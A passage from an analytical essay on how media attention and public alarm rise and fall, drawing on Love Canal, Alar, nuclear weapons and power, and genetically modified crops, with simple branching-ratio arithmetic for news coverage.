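| Vicious circle | Strict regulation makes the public more worried | Worry rises after a new rule, without a new accident |
| Media hype | Journalists look for cases that fit a theme | More stories appear per comparable incident |
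| Reinforcing spirals | Beliefs guide media use, which strengthens beliefs | Repeated interviews show the same people changing in both respects |

Coverage can also affect the evidence scientists collect. Vasterman and two colleagues studied the aftermath of the 1992 Bijlmermeer disaster, when a cargo plane crashed into blocks of flats in Amsterdam. According to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, many victims referred directly to media reports of a link with the disaster when they described their health problems. At Love Canal, Gibbs told residents to report everything to doctors, even an increase from three pimples to five. A health survey taken under those conditions may partly measure how hard people have looked for symptoms. But people near a real poison would look for symptoms too, so we can't tell from the number of complaints alone whether a poison caused them.

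### How silence spreads

In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence". People fear isolation, she argued, so they watch which opinions seem to be gaining or losing support. Those who think they are in the minority speak less, which makes their side look even smaller and silences more of them. Kuran and Sunstein describe the same process among doubters during a scare. A Love Canal resident who thinks the press is overreacting can at first share her doubts with other sceptics. As the sceptics become fewer, she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious, and eventually she either joins the alarm or says nothing.

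The process can suppress a warning just as easily. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that if people who warn about global warming get a reputation as fanatics, others who agree with them will hide their views and delay action on a serious problem. A small shock can end this silence. In the early 1970s, people who asked a smoker to move away risked an angry reply, but by 1999 smokers risked disapproval if they called second-hand smoke harmless.

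Noelle-Neumann's theory concerns which side of an argument people take, but attention can fade without anyone changing sides. For example, an editor sees that rival newspapers have stopped covering waste dumps, concludes that readers have lost interest, and moves her environment reporter to another subject. A congressman then gets fewer questions about dumps at his press briefings and postpones a hearing, so newspapers have one less event to report the next month. Both treat other people's inattention as information about the issue, although neither has learned anything new about the waste. Vasterman makes the related point that journalists follow one another partly because they fear deviating from the rest.

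Low attention does not prove that such a spiral has occurred. Kuran and Sunstein note that tobacco killed about 400,000 Americans a year while governments spent little on fighting it. People may have been used to smoking or thought of it as a private choice. To show a downward spiral, a researcher would need evidence that editors or officials dropped the subject because others had.

### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

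With a branching ratio of *n*, one initial story leads to *n* more on average, then to *n*² in the next round. When *n* is below one, the total, *T*, is

*T* = 1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1/(1 − *n*)

Each of the *n* stories in the first round starts a chain just like the original one, so *T* = 1 + *nT*. Solving for *T* gives the formula.

| Branching ratio | Total stories from one initial story | Stories in the fifth round, per 100 initial stories |
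|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 59 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 77 |

The total becomes very sensitive to *n* as *n* approaches one. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only half a story, while an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. If journalists are already following one another closely, a slightly greater readiness to do so can double the coverage of the same accident. The surge also lasts longer when *n* is higher. After five rounds it is almost gone if *n* is 0.5, but more than half of it remains if *n* is 0.9.

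At a ratio of one, each round is on average as large as the last, so the total has no limit. Above one, the rounds themselves grow. With a ratio of 1.3, 100 initial stories would lead to about 19,000 in the twentieth round, and coverage would soon fill every newspaper. The ratio must therefore fall. Suppose each outlet follows up a story only if it has a fresh angle, so that the ratio is 1.3 multiplied by the share of angles still unused. The ratio would drop below one, and coverage would start to shrink, when that share fell below 1/1.3, or 77 percent. A war or a recession can shrink coverage sooner by taking up space, and so can the boredom and rising costs that Downs described.

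Every upward spiral in coverage ends, but people may stay convinced after they stop talking about a subject. Kuran and Sunstein think a cascade stops when nobody gains by changing what they say in public, and that the resulting opinion can outlast the evidence that produced it. Supporters of the spiral and cycle accounts both expect coverage to fall, so they disagree mainly about where attention settles.

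That level depends on the ratio *n* and on how many stories come from outside the chain, in response to accidents, lawsuits or official reports rather than to earlier coverage. If *m* such stories appear each week, and *m* and *n* stay constant, the same arithmetic implies that coverage settles at *m*/(1 − *n*) stories a week. With five outside stories and a ratio of 0.5, the baseline is ten. In a pure cycle, both numbers return to their old values after the surge, and so does the baseline. But if a new agency's reports raise the number of outside stories to ten, the baseline rises to 20. If instead journalists become quicker to follow up one another's stories, and the ratio rises to 0.6, the baseline is 12.5. If editors drop the issue because others have done so, the ratio might fall to 0.2 and the baseline to about six.

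Superfund could plausibly have raised the baseline level of attention, since it paid for work that could produce news for years. Over decades, however, the EPA's reports are not really independent of earlier coverage, which helped create the programme that publishes them. The surviving evidence is mostly about concern and policy. In 1987 the EPA found that Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, ahead of pesticides and water pollution. But without a count of stories before 1978 and after 1980, it is unclear how much attention the subject received in an ordinary week.

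### Was the alarm a mistake?

Critics object that calling alarm a "cascade" treats it as an error before anyone has examined the danger. Researchers who write about "moral panics" have faced the same objection, and Vasterman asks who decides that a response is a panic. Much of the later evidence from Love Canal supports those who doubted the danger. In 1982 an EPA study based on 6,000 samples reported no evidence of environmental contamination, and the Department of Health and Human Services judged the emergency zone to be as habitable as comparison areas. Follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among residents.

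These results are weaker than they sound. Earlier tests had found carcinogens in basements near the dump, so the 1982 study can't mean that chemicals never leaked. The neighbourhood was also small. Suppose 3,000 people lived there and a particular cancer normally affects one person in 10,000 each year. Researchers would expect three cases in ten years. If the waste had doubled the risk, they would expect six, and chance alone could produce that difference. A longer follow-up, completed by New York's health department in 2008, found overall death rates close to normal but higher rates of some problems at birth, based on small numbers. Serious harm to most residents now looks unlikely, but the evidence does not show that the site was harmless.

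The dispute over Alar was mainly about the size of the risk. The EPA later reduced its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. Two physicians, David Rall and Philip Landrigan, argued in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that the case against Alar had rested on solid science. The NRDC's figures imply that between 20 and 26 million children were exposed, so even the EPA's lower estimate would mean about 80 to 100 cancers. A parent could reasonably think that too many for the sake of better-looking apples. Kuran and Sunstein reply that more expensive apples might harm children's health more than the ban protected it, although they give no estimate of that harm.

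They answer the wider objection by saying that a cascade describes how a belief spreads, whether or not the belief is true. They say that cascades can draw overdue attention to neglected dangers, and that a reader who thinks the response to Love Canal or Alar was justified is disputing an example rather than the theory. This defends the mechanism well, but it does not support their suggestion that cascades are perhaps the leading source of the scares that distort American regulation, because they chose cases in which they thought the response went further than the evidence justified. To learn how often cascades mislead, a researcher would have to include those that spread accurate warnings. Kasperson and colleagues reject the underlying contrast between "true" and "distorted" risk, since people also care about fairness, control and trust. But one child in 4,200 and one in 250,000 are different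 predictions about cancer, and at most one can be right.

Continued public alarm after a correction is not good evidence of a cascade either. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, described an experiment in which people said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the description was vivid, they offered about the same amount even if the risk was ten times larger. A parent who reacts this way would stop buying apples whether the risk was one in 4,200 or one in 111,000, even without talking to any neighbours.

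## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power: fear, protest and policy since 1945

Those who doubted the danger at Love Canal thought the public had worried too much, but the usual complaint about nuclear weapons is that the public worried too little, because attention to them collapsed in the 1960s while the arsenals grew. Americans greeted civilian nuclear power with enthusiasm in the 1950s, many turned against it in the 1970s, and by 2025 most supported it again.

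### Fallout and the test ban

The first wave of attention to nuclear war followed the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Wilson Quarterly's *Long March* describes how physicists who had supported the bombing joined the few who had opposed it. In 1946 they formed the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists to "arouse the American people" to the crisis. Many hoped for international control of atomic energy, but talks at the United Nations stalled, and by the end of 1947 the campaign had lost most of its force.

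The next wave was much larger. The historian Paul Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, dates it from 1954, when American hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and strontium-90 began to appear in wheat and milk in 1959. American magazines published far more articles about nuclear weapons from 1954. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began its campaign in 1957, and Women Strike for Peace soon brought 50,000 women to demonstrations in sixty cities. In Britain, the Aldermaston marches drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. The American government added to the alarm by distributing 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet.

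In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, "especially nuclear war", as the country's most urgent problem. On 24 September 1963 the Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. By 1965 the share naming war had dropped to 16 percent. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the union disbanded. In a 1969 Gallup poll that asked for the two or three most important problems, 2 percent named the danger of nuclear war.

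The fall from 64 to 2 percent exaggerates the change. The 1959 figure covers war in general, while the 1969 figure covers only nuclear war, and 63 percent of the 1969 respondents named Vietnam. Some of them had probably worried about war throughout the decade, but about a different war by 1969. The decline also came later in other countries. An estimated 200,000 people joined Easter marches against nuclear weapons in 1962, rising to half a million by 1964. Still, the American figure had already fallen to 16 percent when the Vietnam escalation began, and magazine coverage dropped steeply after 1963.

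### Boyer's explanation

Boyer rejects the most comforting explanation, that the danger had shrunk, because the United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. Both superpowers kept improving their weapons, and American engineers developed missiles that could carry up to sixteen warheads and send each to a separate target.

Boyer also finds two popular theories incomplete. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people numb themselves to a threat too terrible to contemplate. Others blamed the Pentagon and its contractors, which had the money and influence to quiet opposition. Boyer accepts that both factors existed, but they were also present in the 1950s, when Americans marched, built shelters and watched films about the end of the world. Because these factors were constant, they cannot by themselves explain a sudden change.

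Boyer's own explanation combines five developments, including the treaties and the thaw in relations with Moscow, which made war seem less likely. He allows that this perception had "a certain rational basis", since fear depends on both the number of weapons and the chance that someone will use them. A person in 1972 could reasonably have thought war less likely than during the Cuban missile crisis, even though a war would have destroyed more.

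The danger also became less visible. Testing moved underground, officials played down civil defence, and television had little to film. Far fewer nuclear novels and films appeared, which Boyer thinks made the danger still easier to ignore. This is a downward spiral, although he infers it from the sequence of events and does not show that editors or film studios dropped the subject because others had. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator on atomic energy, had warned in December 1946 that people would get used to the danger and find it less and less threatening.

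Meanwhile, the "peaceful atom" gave people something pleasant to associate with nuclear technology. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), promised cheap power, medical wonders and reactors in park-like settings. In a 1967 speech he asked whether Americans needed to fear their nuclear future and answered no, without mentioning weapons. Nuclear strategy had become the work of a small group of experts whose language few citizens understood. According to their theory of deterrence, each side's weapons would keep the other from attacking, so a larger arsenal no longer seemed to make war more likely.

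Finally, the Vietnam War drew away the people who might have kept public attention on nuclear weapons. The agenda for a SANE board meeting in July 1966 was mostly about Vietnam, with disarmament, testing and the spread of nuclear weapons combined in a single line, item 9. In 1969 the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name. The student radicals of the New Left distrusted SANE as stuffy and elitist, and their organisers found that poor city residents cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race. The radicals also assumed, as deterrence theorists did, that the rational managers in Washington would avoid a nuclear war.

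The dates of these causes distinguish them more clearly than Boyer does. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already describing the change of mood in January 1964. America's major escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965, the nuclear power programme gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, and the government publicised deterrence theory most later in that decade. These developments help explain why attention stayed low, but they came too late to have started most of the fall, whereas the thaw and the end of visible testing came at the right time. *Peace Magazine* adds a simpler reason, that some activists were exhausted after ten years of campaigning.

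### What a partial treaty did to attention

Fallout was a real hazard that had contaminated people's milk, so it made sense to worry less about it once the test ban had stopped most atmospheric testing. But campaigners had used fallout to draw attention to the weapons themselves. The weapons remained after the treaty, and their danger was harder to show because it could not be measured in people's food.

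It also cut off a source of news. Suppose tests had prompted 20 stories a week and other nuclear events five, and every two stories led directly to one more. Coverage would settle at 50 stories a week. Without the 20 test stories it would settle at ten, even if journalists and readers cared as much as before. Superfund, by contrast, probably added to the supply of news.

Many supporters of the test ban thought that they had won and that more agreements would follow. This differs from Downs's explanation, in which people lose interest partly because they discover what a solution would cost. Governments kept working on the subject after most of the public had stopped thinking about it, agreeing on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and beginning arms talks in 1969.

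The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because it came less than a year after the Cuban crisis and at the start of the thaw. Attention might have fallen in 1964 without the treaty, but tests would probably still have revived it from time to time, as they had throughout the 1950s.

### The freeze campaign and nuclear fear since

Attention returned in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine attributes the revival to radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War and the renewed Cold War. In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal for both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" was easy to understand without knowing about missile types, so it avoided the expert language that Boyer thought had kept people out. In June 1982 a crowd estimated at up to a million filled Central Park and the surrounding streets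 in New York, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983.

A recent change of mind about nuclear war does not explain why people took part. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than fifty studies and found that Americans' beliefs had changed very little since 1945. In the early 1950s the average person put the chance of another world war at about even. Thirty years later, people in Pittsburgh gave nuclear war a one-in-three chance within their lifetimes, and people in Chicago gave it one in two. The main change was that about 70 percent rated their own chances of survival as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s.

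These beliefs led to little worry and less action. Fiske reports that 77 percent of Americans supported a mutual freeze, but most of them never joined an organisation, signed a petition or wrote to a representative about it. She compares the average citizen to a friend with cancer who knows she has a one-in-three chance of dying from it, but seldom mentions it and goes on with her life. A movement can therefore grow or shrink greatly as a small minority becomes active or tired, while majority opinion hardly changes.

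The third wave also receded. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and the Cold War ended soon afterwards. *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, describes a long period of public apathy since the freeze and compares it with the one Boyer studied. The comparison is imperfect because the United States and Russia greatly reduced their arsenals after the Cold War, whereas the superpowers of the 1960s were expanding theirs.

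People have continued to express concern about nuclear war when asked. In a YouGov survey in the spring of 2025, about 45 percent of Americans thought another world war was likely within five to ten years. In the United States and five European countries, 68 to 76 percent of respondents expected such a war to involve nuclear weapons. Fiske reports that in surveys since 1946, 63 to 79 percent of Americans expected the next major war to be nuclear. The questions and countries differ, but the similar percentages suggest that this belief outlasted all three waves.

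### How nuclear power lost its protectors

Civilian reactors were supposed to be the beneficial use of nuclear technology. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their 1993 book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) wrote that Americans in 1955 were convinced that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, they argued, Americans were just as firmly convinced that it was dangerous. Nuclear power's policy image, the shared public understanding of what it is and whether it is good or bad, had reversed.

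While nuclear power had a good public image, a small circle made the decisions. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and one committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, supervised the AEC for both houses of Congress. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982) describes the committee as dominating the atomic programme from 1947 until the mid-1970s, often behind closed doors. Jones and Baumgartner (2010), in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, call such an arrangement a policy monopoly, in which an institution limits who can take part and a popular idea, such as progress or economic growth, gives everyone else a reason not to interfere. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, adds that insiders can keep outsiders away by presenting a subject as technical or dull.

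Critics who cannot win inside a monopoly can look for another venue, an institution with the authority to decide the issue. In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, who was teaching himself about reactors, found an AEC notice in the *Federal Register* giving public groups thirty days to request a hearing on the licence for Boston Edison's new Pilgrim plant. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts that the press had ignored the notice. Ford wrote to the Boston newspapers, got one brief article in the *Globe*, and set out to ensure that a hearing took place.

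Ford was soon working with the physicist Henry Kendall and the Union of Concerned Scientists on the larger question of whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a reactor core from melting. At national hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the AEC's own experts expressed doubts, which gave reporters a better story than an outsider's complaint. A federal court had ruled in 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC must take environmental effects seriously when it licensed reactors. Williams's *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America* describes some opponents who used licensing hearings and state ballots, and others who preferred non-violent direct action at the plants.

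To measure the change, Baumgartner and Jones used records of congressional hearings and the *Readers' Guide*, an index of magazine articles. They classified article titles, a rough guide to content, as favourable or unfavourable to the industry. Favourable titles dominated in the 1950s, but unfavourable ones had overtaken them by about 1970. Congressional hearings became more frequent and more critical, and committees that had left the subject to the Joint Committee began to hold their own. Congress split the AEC in 1974, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

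All this happened before 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities had also cut their orders by then, from about forty reactors in 1973 to only two in 1978. In *Nuclear Power*, Cohen and Lichter observed in the early 1980s that there had been no new orders since the accident, and they put much of the blame on the growing influence of activists and the mass media over decisions once left to professionals. They are right about the orders, but orders had almost stopped before the accident, so it caused little of the decline.

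The public turned against nuclear power later than Baumgartner and Jones suggest. In June 1976 Californians rejected a measure to restrict it by about two to one, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. National polls generally showed majorities in favour of building more plants until Three Mile Island. Magazine coverage and hearings had therefore become negative several years before most citizens changed their minds, and nuclear power lost its protected position while it was still fairly popular.

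*The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) challenges the order of events more directly. It argues that changes in financial and energy markets weakened the industry in the early 1970s, that the industry's political defenders then came forward and gave opponents a visible target, and that the protest movement followed. High construction costs and weak demand for electricity certainly did much of the damage to the industry between 1972 and 1982. But Ford was demanding a hearing in 1971, before the 1973 oil crisis upset energy markets, so this account explains the mass protests of the later 1970s better than it explains the first challenges at hearings. Safety disputes and financial problems also made each other worse, because disputes delayed plants, delays raised their cost, and expensive plants had fewer defenders.

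### Bursts, stable periods and institutions that remain

In Baumgartner and Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, one process explains both why a policy monopoly lasts and why it can collapse quickly. During stable periods, negative feedback makes disturbances smaller. For example, a fisherman in 1958 might object to a planned reactor. The AEC would reply with a report from its engineers, the Joint Committee would see no reason for a hearing, and the local paper would print a paragraph. Other fishermen would conclude that objecting is a waste of time.

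In a burst, positive feedback makes disturbances larger. In 1973, the same objection gets a licensing hearing, where an engineer admits to doubts. A national newspaper reports them, and a senator on another committee sees a chance to become known on the issue. He holds his own hearing, which attracts new critics, and their lawsuits produce documents for the next story. More institutions have a reason to take the objection seriously than in 1958, and each one that does makes it easier for the next. This can happen even if the reactor has become no more dangerous.

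A burst ends when new institutions and rules settle the question for a time, and these in turn resist change. Jones and Baumgartner stress that such institutions can remain for decades and give an "illusion of equilibrium". Congress created the AEC in 1946, and few citizens paid attention to it for most of its 28 years. The NRC has been just as durable. Even in years when hardly anyone outside the industry thought about reactors, a company that wanted to build one still needed the NRC's approval.

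Reactors also outlast public attention. The reversal of the 1970s stopped expansion but left in place the plants built during the earlier enthusiasm. Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* (1985) pointed out that nuclear plants were producing as much electricity as the whole country had used 25 years earlier, despite continued opposition.

Downs's theory fits this history less well. His sequence begins when the public discovers a problem, whereas nuclear power first came to public attention as a solution. Baumgartner and Jones describe both waves of enthusiasm, which create institutions to support an activity, and waves of criticism, which break those institutions up. In the book they associate the enthusiastic kind with Downs, who also thought that confidence in a solution could lead to new programmes. Downs emphasised that the problem usually remains unsolved after attention falls.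 Baumgartner and Jones differ from him mainly by emphasising that the people with the power to decide about it may have changed completely. A graph of news stories could show the same peak whether or not this had happened, so testing their theory requires evidence about institutions as well as coverage.

The American system offers critics many venues, so the theory might work only there. France, with a centralised state and a single national electricity company, went on to get more than 75 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, while the American share never exceeded about 20 percent. This contrast fits the idea that venues matter, although France also had little coal and a stronger wish for energy independence. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones, in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, argue that sudden policy changes should occur in other systems too, because no government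 can attend to everything at once. They cite similar patterns in the distribution of budget changes.

### Does more coverage create more opposition?

The sociologist Allan Mazur proposed in 1981 that heavy coverage can turn people against a disputed technology, even when journalists treat both sides fairly. A balanced article quotes one expert who calls a reactor safe and another who does not. Readers cannot judge which expert is right, but they learn that experts disagree, and they may oppose the reactor as a precaution.

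Mazur compared trends in coverage and opinion for nuclear power and for the fluoridation of drinking water. In both controversies, opposition tended to rise and fall with coverage. After Three Mile Island, opposition to nuclear power rose sharply, then fell back within a few months as the story left the front pages. This fall is his strongest evidence. If people had simply learned from the accident that reactors were riskier than they had thought, their opposition should have lasted, since nobody had retracted the bad news.

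The amount of coverage is hard to separate from the events that cause it. An accident produces both news stories and good reason for fear, and strong opposition can lead editors to publish more. The tone of coverage could also matter. Cohen and Lichter noted that most scientific experts still strongly supported nuclear energy as public opposition grew, and critics of the press took this as a sign that journalists had not portrayed expert opinion accurately. The Dutch researcher Jan Gutteling tested Mazur's hypothesis on another technology in 2005 and found little support for it. The hypothesis also has to be limited to technologies already in dispute, since heavy coverage in the 1950s accompanied enthusiasm for nuclear power.

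### Three accidents with different consequences

The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation. The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 contaminated large parts of Europe, and in March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The political effect of these accidents did not depend only on their size, since in some countries Three Mile Island mattered more than at least one of the larger accidents.

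In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm could follow, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Such an event changes the agenda most when organised groups are ready to use it. Environmental groups can respond to an oil spill at once with pictures of dying birds and a bill they have already drafted. Hurricanes often do far more damage, but no comparable movement campaigns against them, so Congress tends to concentrate on relief.

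Nuclear power has organised supporters and opponents, who dispute what accidents show. After Three Mile Island, opponents could say that the accident confirmed their warnings, while the industry could say that the containment building had worked and nobody had died. Because the accident caused no visible destruction outside the plant, each side kept its interpretation. The accident led to large demonstrations and stricter safety rules, but Congress did not shut the industry down.

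Countries responded differently to nuclear accidents, which fits Birkland's emphasis on mobilisation. In 1987, the year after Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy then closed its reactors. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a Green party before the Fukushima accident, and within months of it the government decided to shut every plant by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. In the United States, the NRC ordered safety improvements after Fukushima, but in February 2012 it also approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

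American opinion after Fukushima partly resembles the pattern Mazur described. In a CBS News poll taken during the crisis, 43 percent approved of building more nuclear plants, down from 57 percent in 2008. Gallup, which asked a different question, found 57 percent in favour of nuclear energy both just before the accident and a year later. The accident seems to have frightened many Americans for a while without changing their long-term view.

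### Support returns

Gallup's figure has since moved much further, without a major accident. It fell to 44 percent in 2016, when energy was cheap and few people worried about shortages, then rose to 51 percent in 2022, 55 percent in 2023 and 61 percent in 2025, one point below the record set in 2010. The Pew Research Center found a similar rise in support for building more plants, from 43 percent in 2020 to 59 percent in 2025. Concern about climate change and growing demand for electricity have given nuclear power a new image as a steady source of power that emits almost no carbon dioxide.

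The reversal of the 1970s was therefore not permanent in public opinion. This does not contradict Jones and Baumgartner, who expect new ideas to make policy monopolies unstable in the long run, but a weakness of their theory is that it does not predict whether a reversal will last twenty years or fifty. The recovery in the polls also took about nine years, which looks more like gradual drift than a burst.

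Policy has begun to follow. In 2024 Congress passed a law, with large majorities from both parties, requiring the NRC to license new reactors more efficiently. That year the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor also agreed to restart it to supply Microsoft. Construction is much harder to revive. The two Vogtle reactors began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget. They were the first reactors ordered by an American utility since the early 1970s to be completed.

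## Genetic engineering: one technology, different attention in America and Europe

Genetic engineering allows a closer comparison between countries than nuclear power does, because by the late 1990s companies were trying to sell food from the same modified seeds in both America and Europe. The technique first attracted public attention in the 1970s, when it existed only in laboratories and scientists were the first to raise the alarm.

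### The scientists' moratorium

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The virus could make human cells in a dish cancerous. Microbiologists urged Berg to stop because of the danger to people, and he called off the experiment in early 1972 (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Soon afterwards other researchers found an enzyme that cut DNA so that the pieces could rejoin on their own, which made recombinant DNA much easier to produce.

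In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend the most dangerous experiments until experts had assessed the hazards. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The following February, 153 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They included 16 journalists, who had to stay for the whole meeting and file nothing until it ended.

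The organisers limited the discussion to how scientists could do the research safely, leaving out whether they should do it at all. Berg recalled that the debate changed direction when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. The British biologist Sydney Brenner proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory as an additional safeguard. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, issued guidelines based on these ideas. The riskiest permitted work required airlocks and showers, and some experiments required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

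Botelho notes that scholars have long criticised Asilomar as insular self-regulation. The organisers did invite Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People. When he could not come, they turned down the junior colleague he suggested because they wanted senior participants.

### Cambridge, Congress and the end of the alarm

The NIH issued its guidelines on the day the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised meeting about banning the research altogether, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned in Time's *Doomsday* that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". On 7 July the council voted 5–4 to pause certain experiments for three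 months, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported, and it later extended the pause.

The city then asked a board of residents for advice. Its members included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had experience in biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They met twice a week for four months and unanimously recommended letting the work go ahead under safety rules. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that was only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines.

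Time expected a federal law to follow. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over several years, but none passed. Peterson attributes this partly to disagreements within Congress and partly to lobbying by scientists, who wanted the NIH to keep control. The NIH suited them because it understood their work and could not regulate anyone it did not employ or fund.

Scientific workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and researchers resumed work with no known escapes. By 1980 journalists were writing less about disasters and more about new medicines and crops. The simplest explanation is that the evidence had become reassuring, though boredom may have contributed. Downs's account of unsolved problems therefore does not apply well here.

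The NIH loosened its guidelines repeatedly but did not abolish them. It also enlarged the committee that advised on them and reserved a third of the seats for people who were not scientists. In Cambridge the ordinance was still in force decades later, according to Gizmodo. (The National Library of Medicine's history says that none of the proposed legal controls became law, which is true of Congress but not of Cambridge.)

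### Counting American stories about modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops brought recombinant DNA from the laboratory into farming and food. In *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (2006), the communication researchers Nisbet and Huge tried to explain why this caused so little controversy in the United States. They collected 767 news and opinion articles on the subject, published in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004.

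In their model, four influences explain the rises and falls in Downs's cycle. The first is the policy arena, which is much the same as a venue. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) favour technical arguments, whereas Congress and the White House respond more to moral ones. The second is the "frame", the central idea used to explain what an issue is about, which campaigners and companies compete to set. The third is the type of journalist, which matters because newspapers have more political reporters than science writers and give politics more space. The fourth, as in Downs's account, is competition from other issues for attention.

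Nisbet and Huge scored each article on nine frames. They classed five as technical, including markets and regulation, and four as dramatic, including ethics and political conflict. A frame received two points if it dominated the article or appeared in its opening, one if it was otherwise present, and none if it was absent. For example, a story about a food recall that opened with the company's share price and later mentioned doubts about safety would score two for markets and one for scientific uncertainty.

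The table shows their counts, yearly rates calculated from those counts, and the percentage of articles by each type of reporter. The remaining articles were mostly letters, other opinion pieces, and reports by foreign correspondents and news agencies.

| Period | Articles | Per year | Science writers | Business reporters | Political and general reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–87 | 86 | 11 | 38% | 14% | 1% |
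| 1988–94 | 99 | 14 | 23% | 11% | 12% |
| 1995–97 | 33 | 11 | 15% | 27% | 0% |
| 1998–99 | 139 | 70 | 15% | 25% | 1% |
| 2000–02 | 305 | 102 | 9% | 32% | 12% |
| 2003–04 | 105 | 53 | 4% | 40% | 2% |

Coverage reached a small peak of 31 articles in 1987, after the Reagan administration divided responsibility for GM products among three existing agencies. It then fell to fewer than 20 articles a year for most of the 1990s. In May 1999 a letter in the journal *Nature* reported that monarch butterfly caterpillars had died after eating pollen from GM corn. Coverage then rose and peaked in 2000.

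Nisbet and Huge call this a classic Downsian pattern, and the surge of 1987 fits that description. The later surge could equally be a ratchet, since the newspapers published about five times as many articles a year in 2003 and 2004 as in the mid-1990s. But two years are too few to establish a new baseline, especially since the American government began a trade dispute with Europe over GM food in 2003, which itself generated coverage.

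### The taco shells

The 2000 peak in attention began with Larry Bohlen, an environmental campaigner who suspected that a GM corn called StarLink was getting into human food. Regulators had approved StarLink only for animals because it might cause allergies. Bohlen sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them. He then searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be receptive and chose Marc Kaufman of the *Washington Post*. Kaufman's story appeared on 18 September, and Kraft recalled its taco shells four days later. Other companies recalled millions of products, and Aventis, which had developed the corn, faced estimated losses of $100 million.

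This was a sudden event, and an organised group was ready to use it. Birkland's work on nuclear accidents and oil spills suggests that this combination should have moved the issue up the agenda. In December reporters also learned that the Environmental Protection Agency had known of contamination since 1997. Yet regulation changed little, and polls found hardly any increase in public concern. The story competed for attention with a presidential election and the dispute over Florida's votes. Nisbet and Huge searched for articles published in 2000 and found 155 on plant biotechnology, 234 on climate change, 403 on nuclear energy and 774 on Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute.

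### Why the issue stayed small

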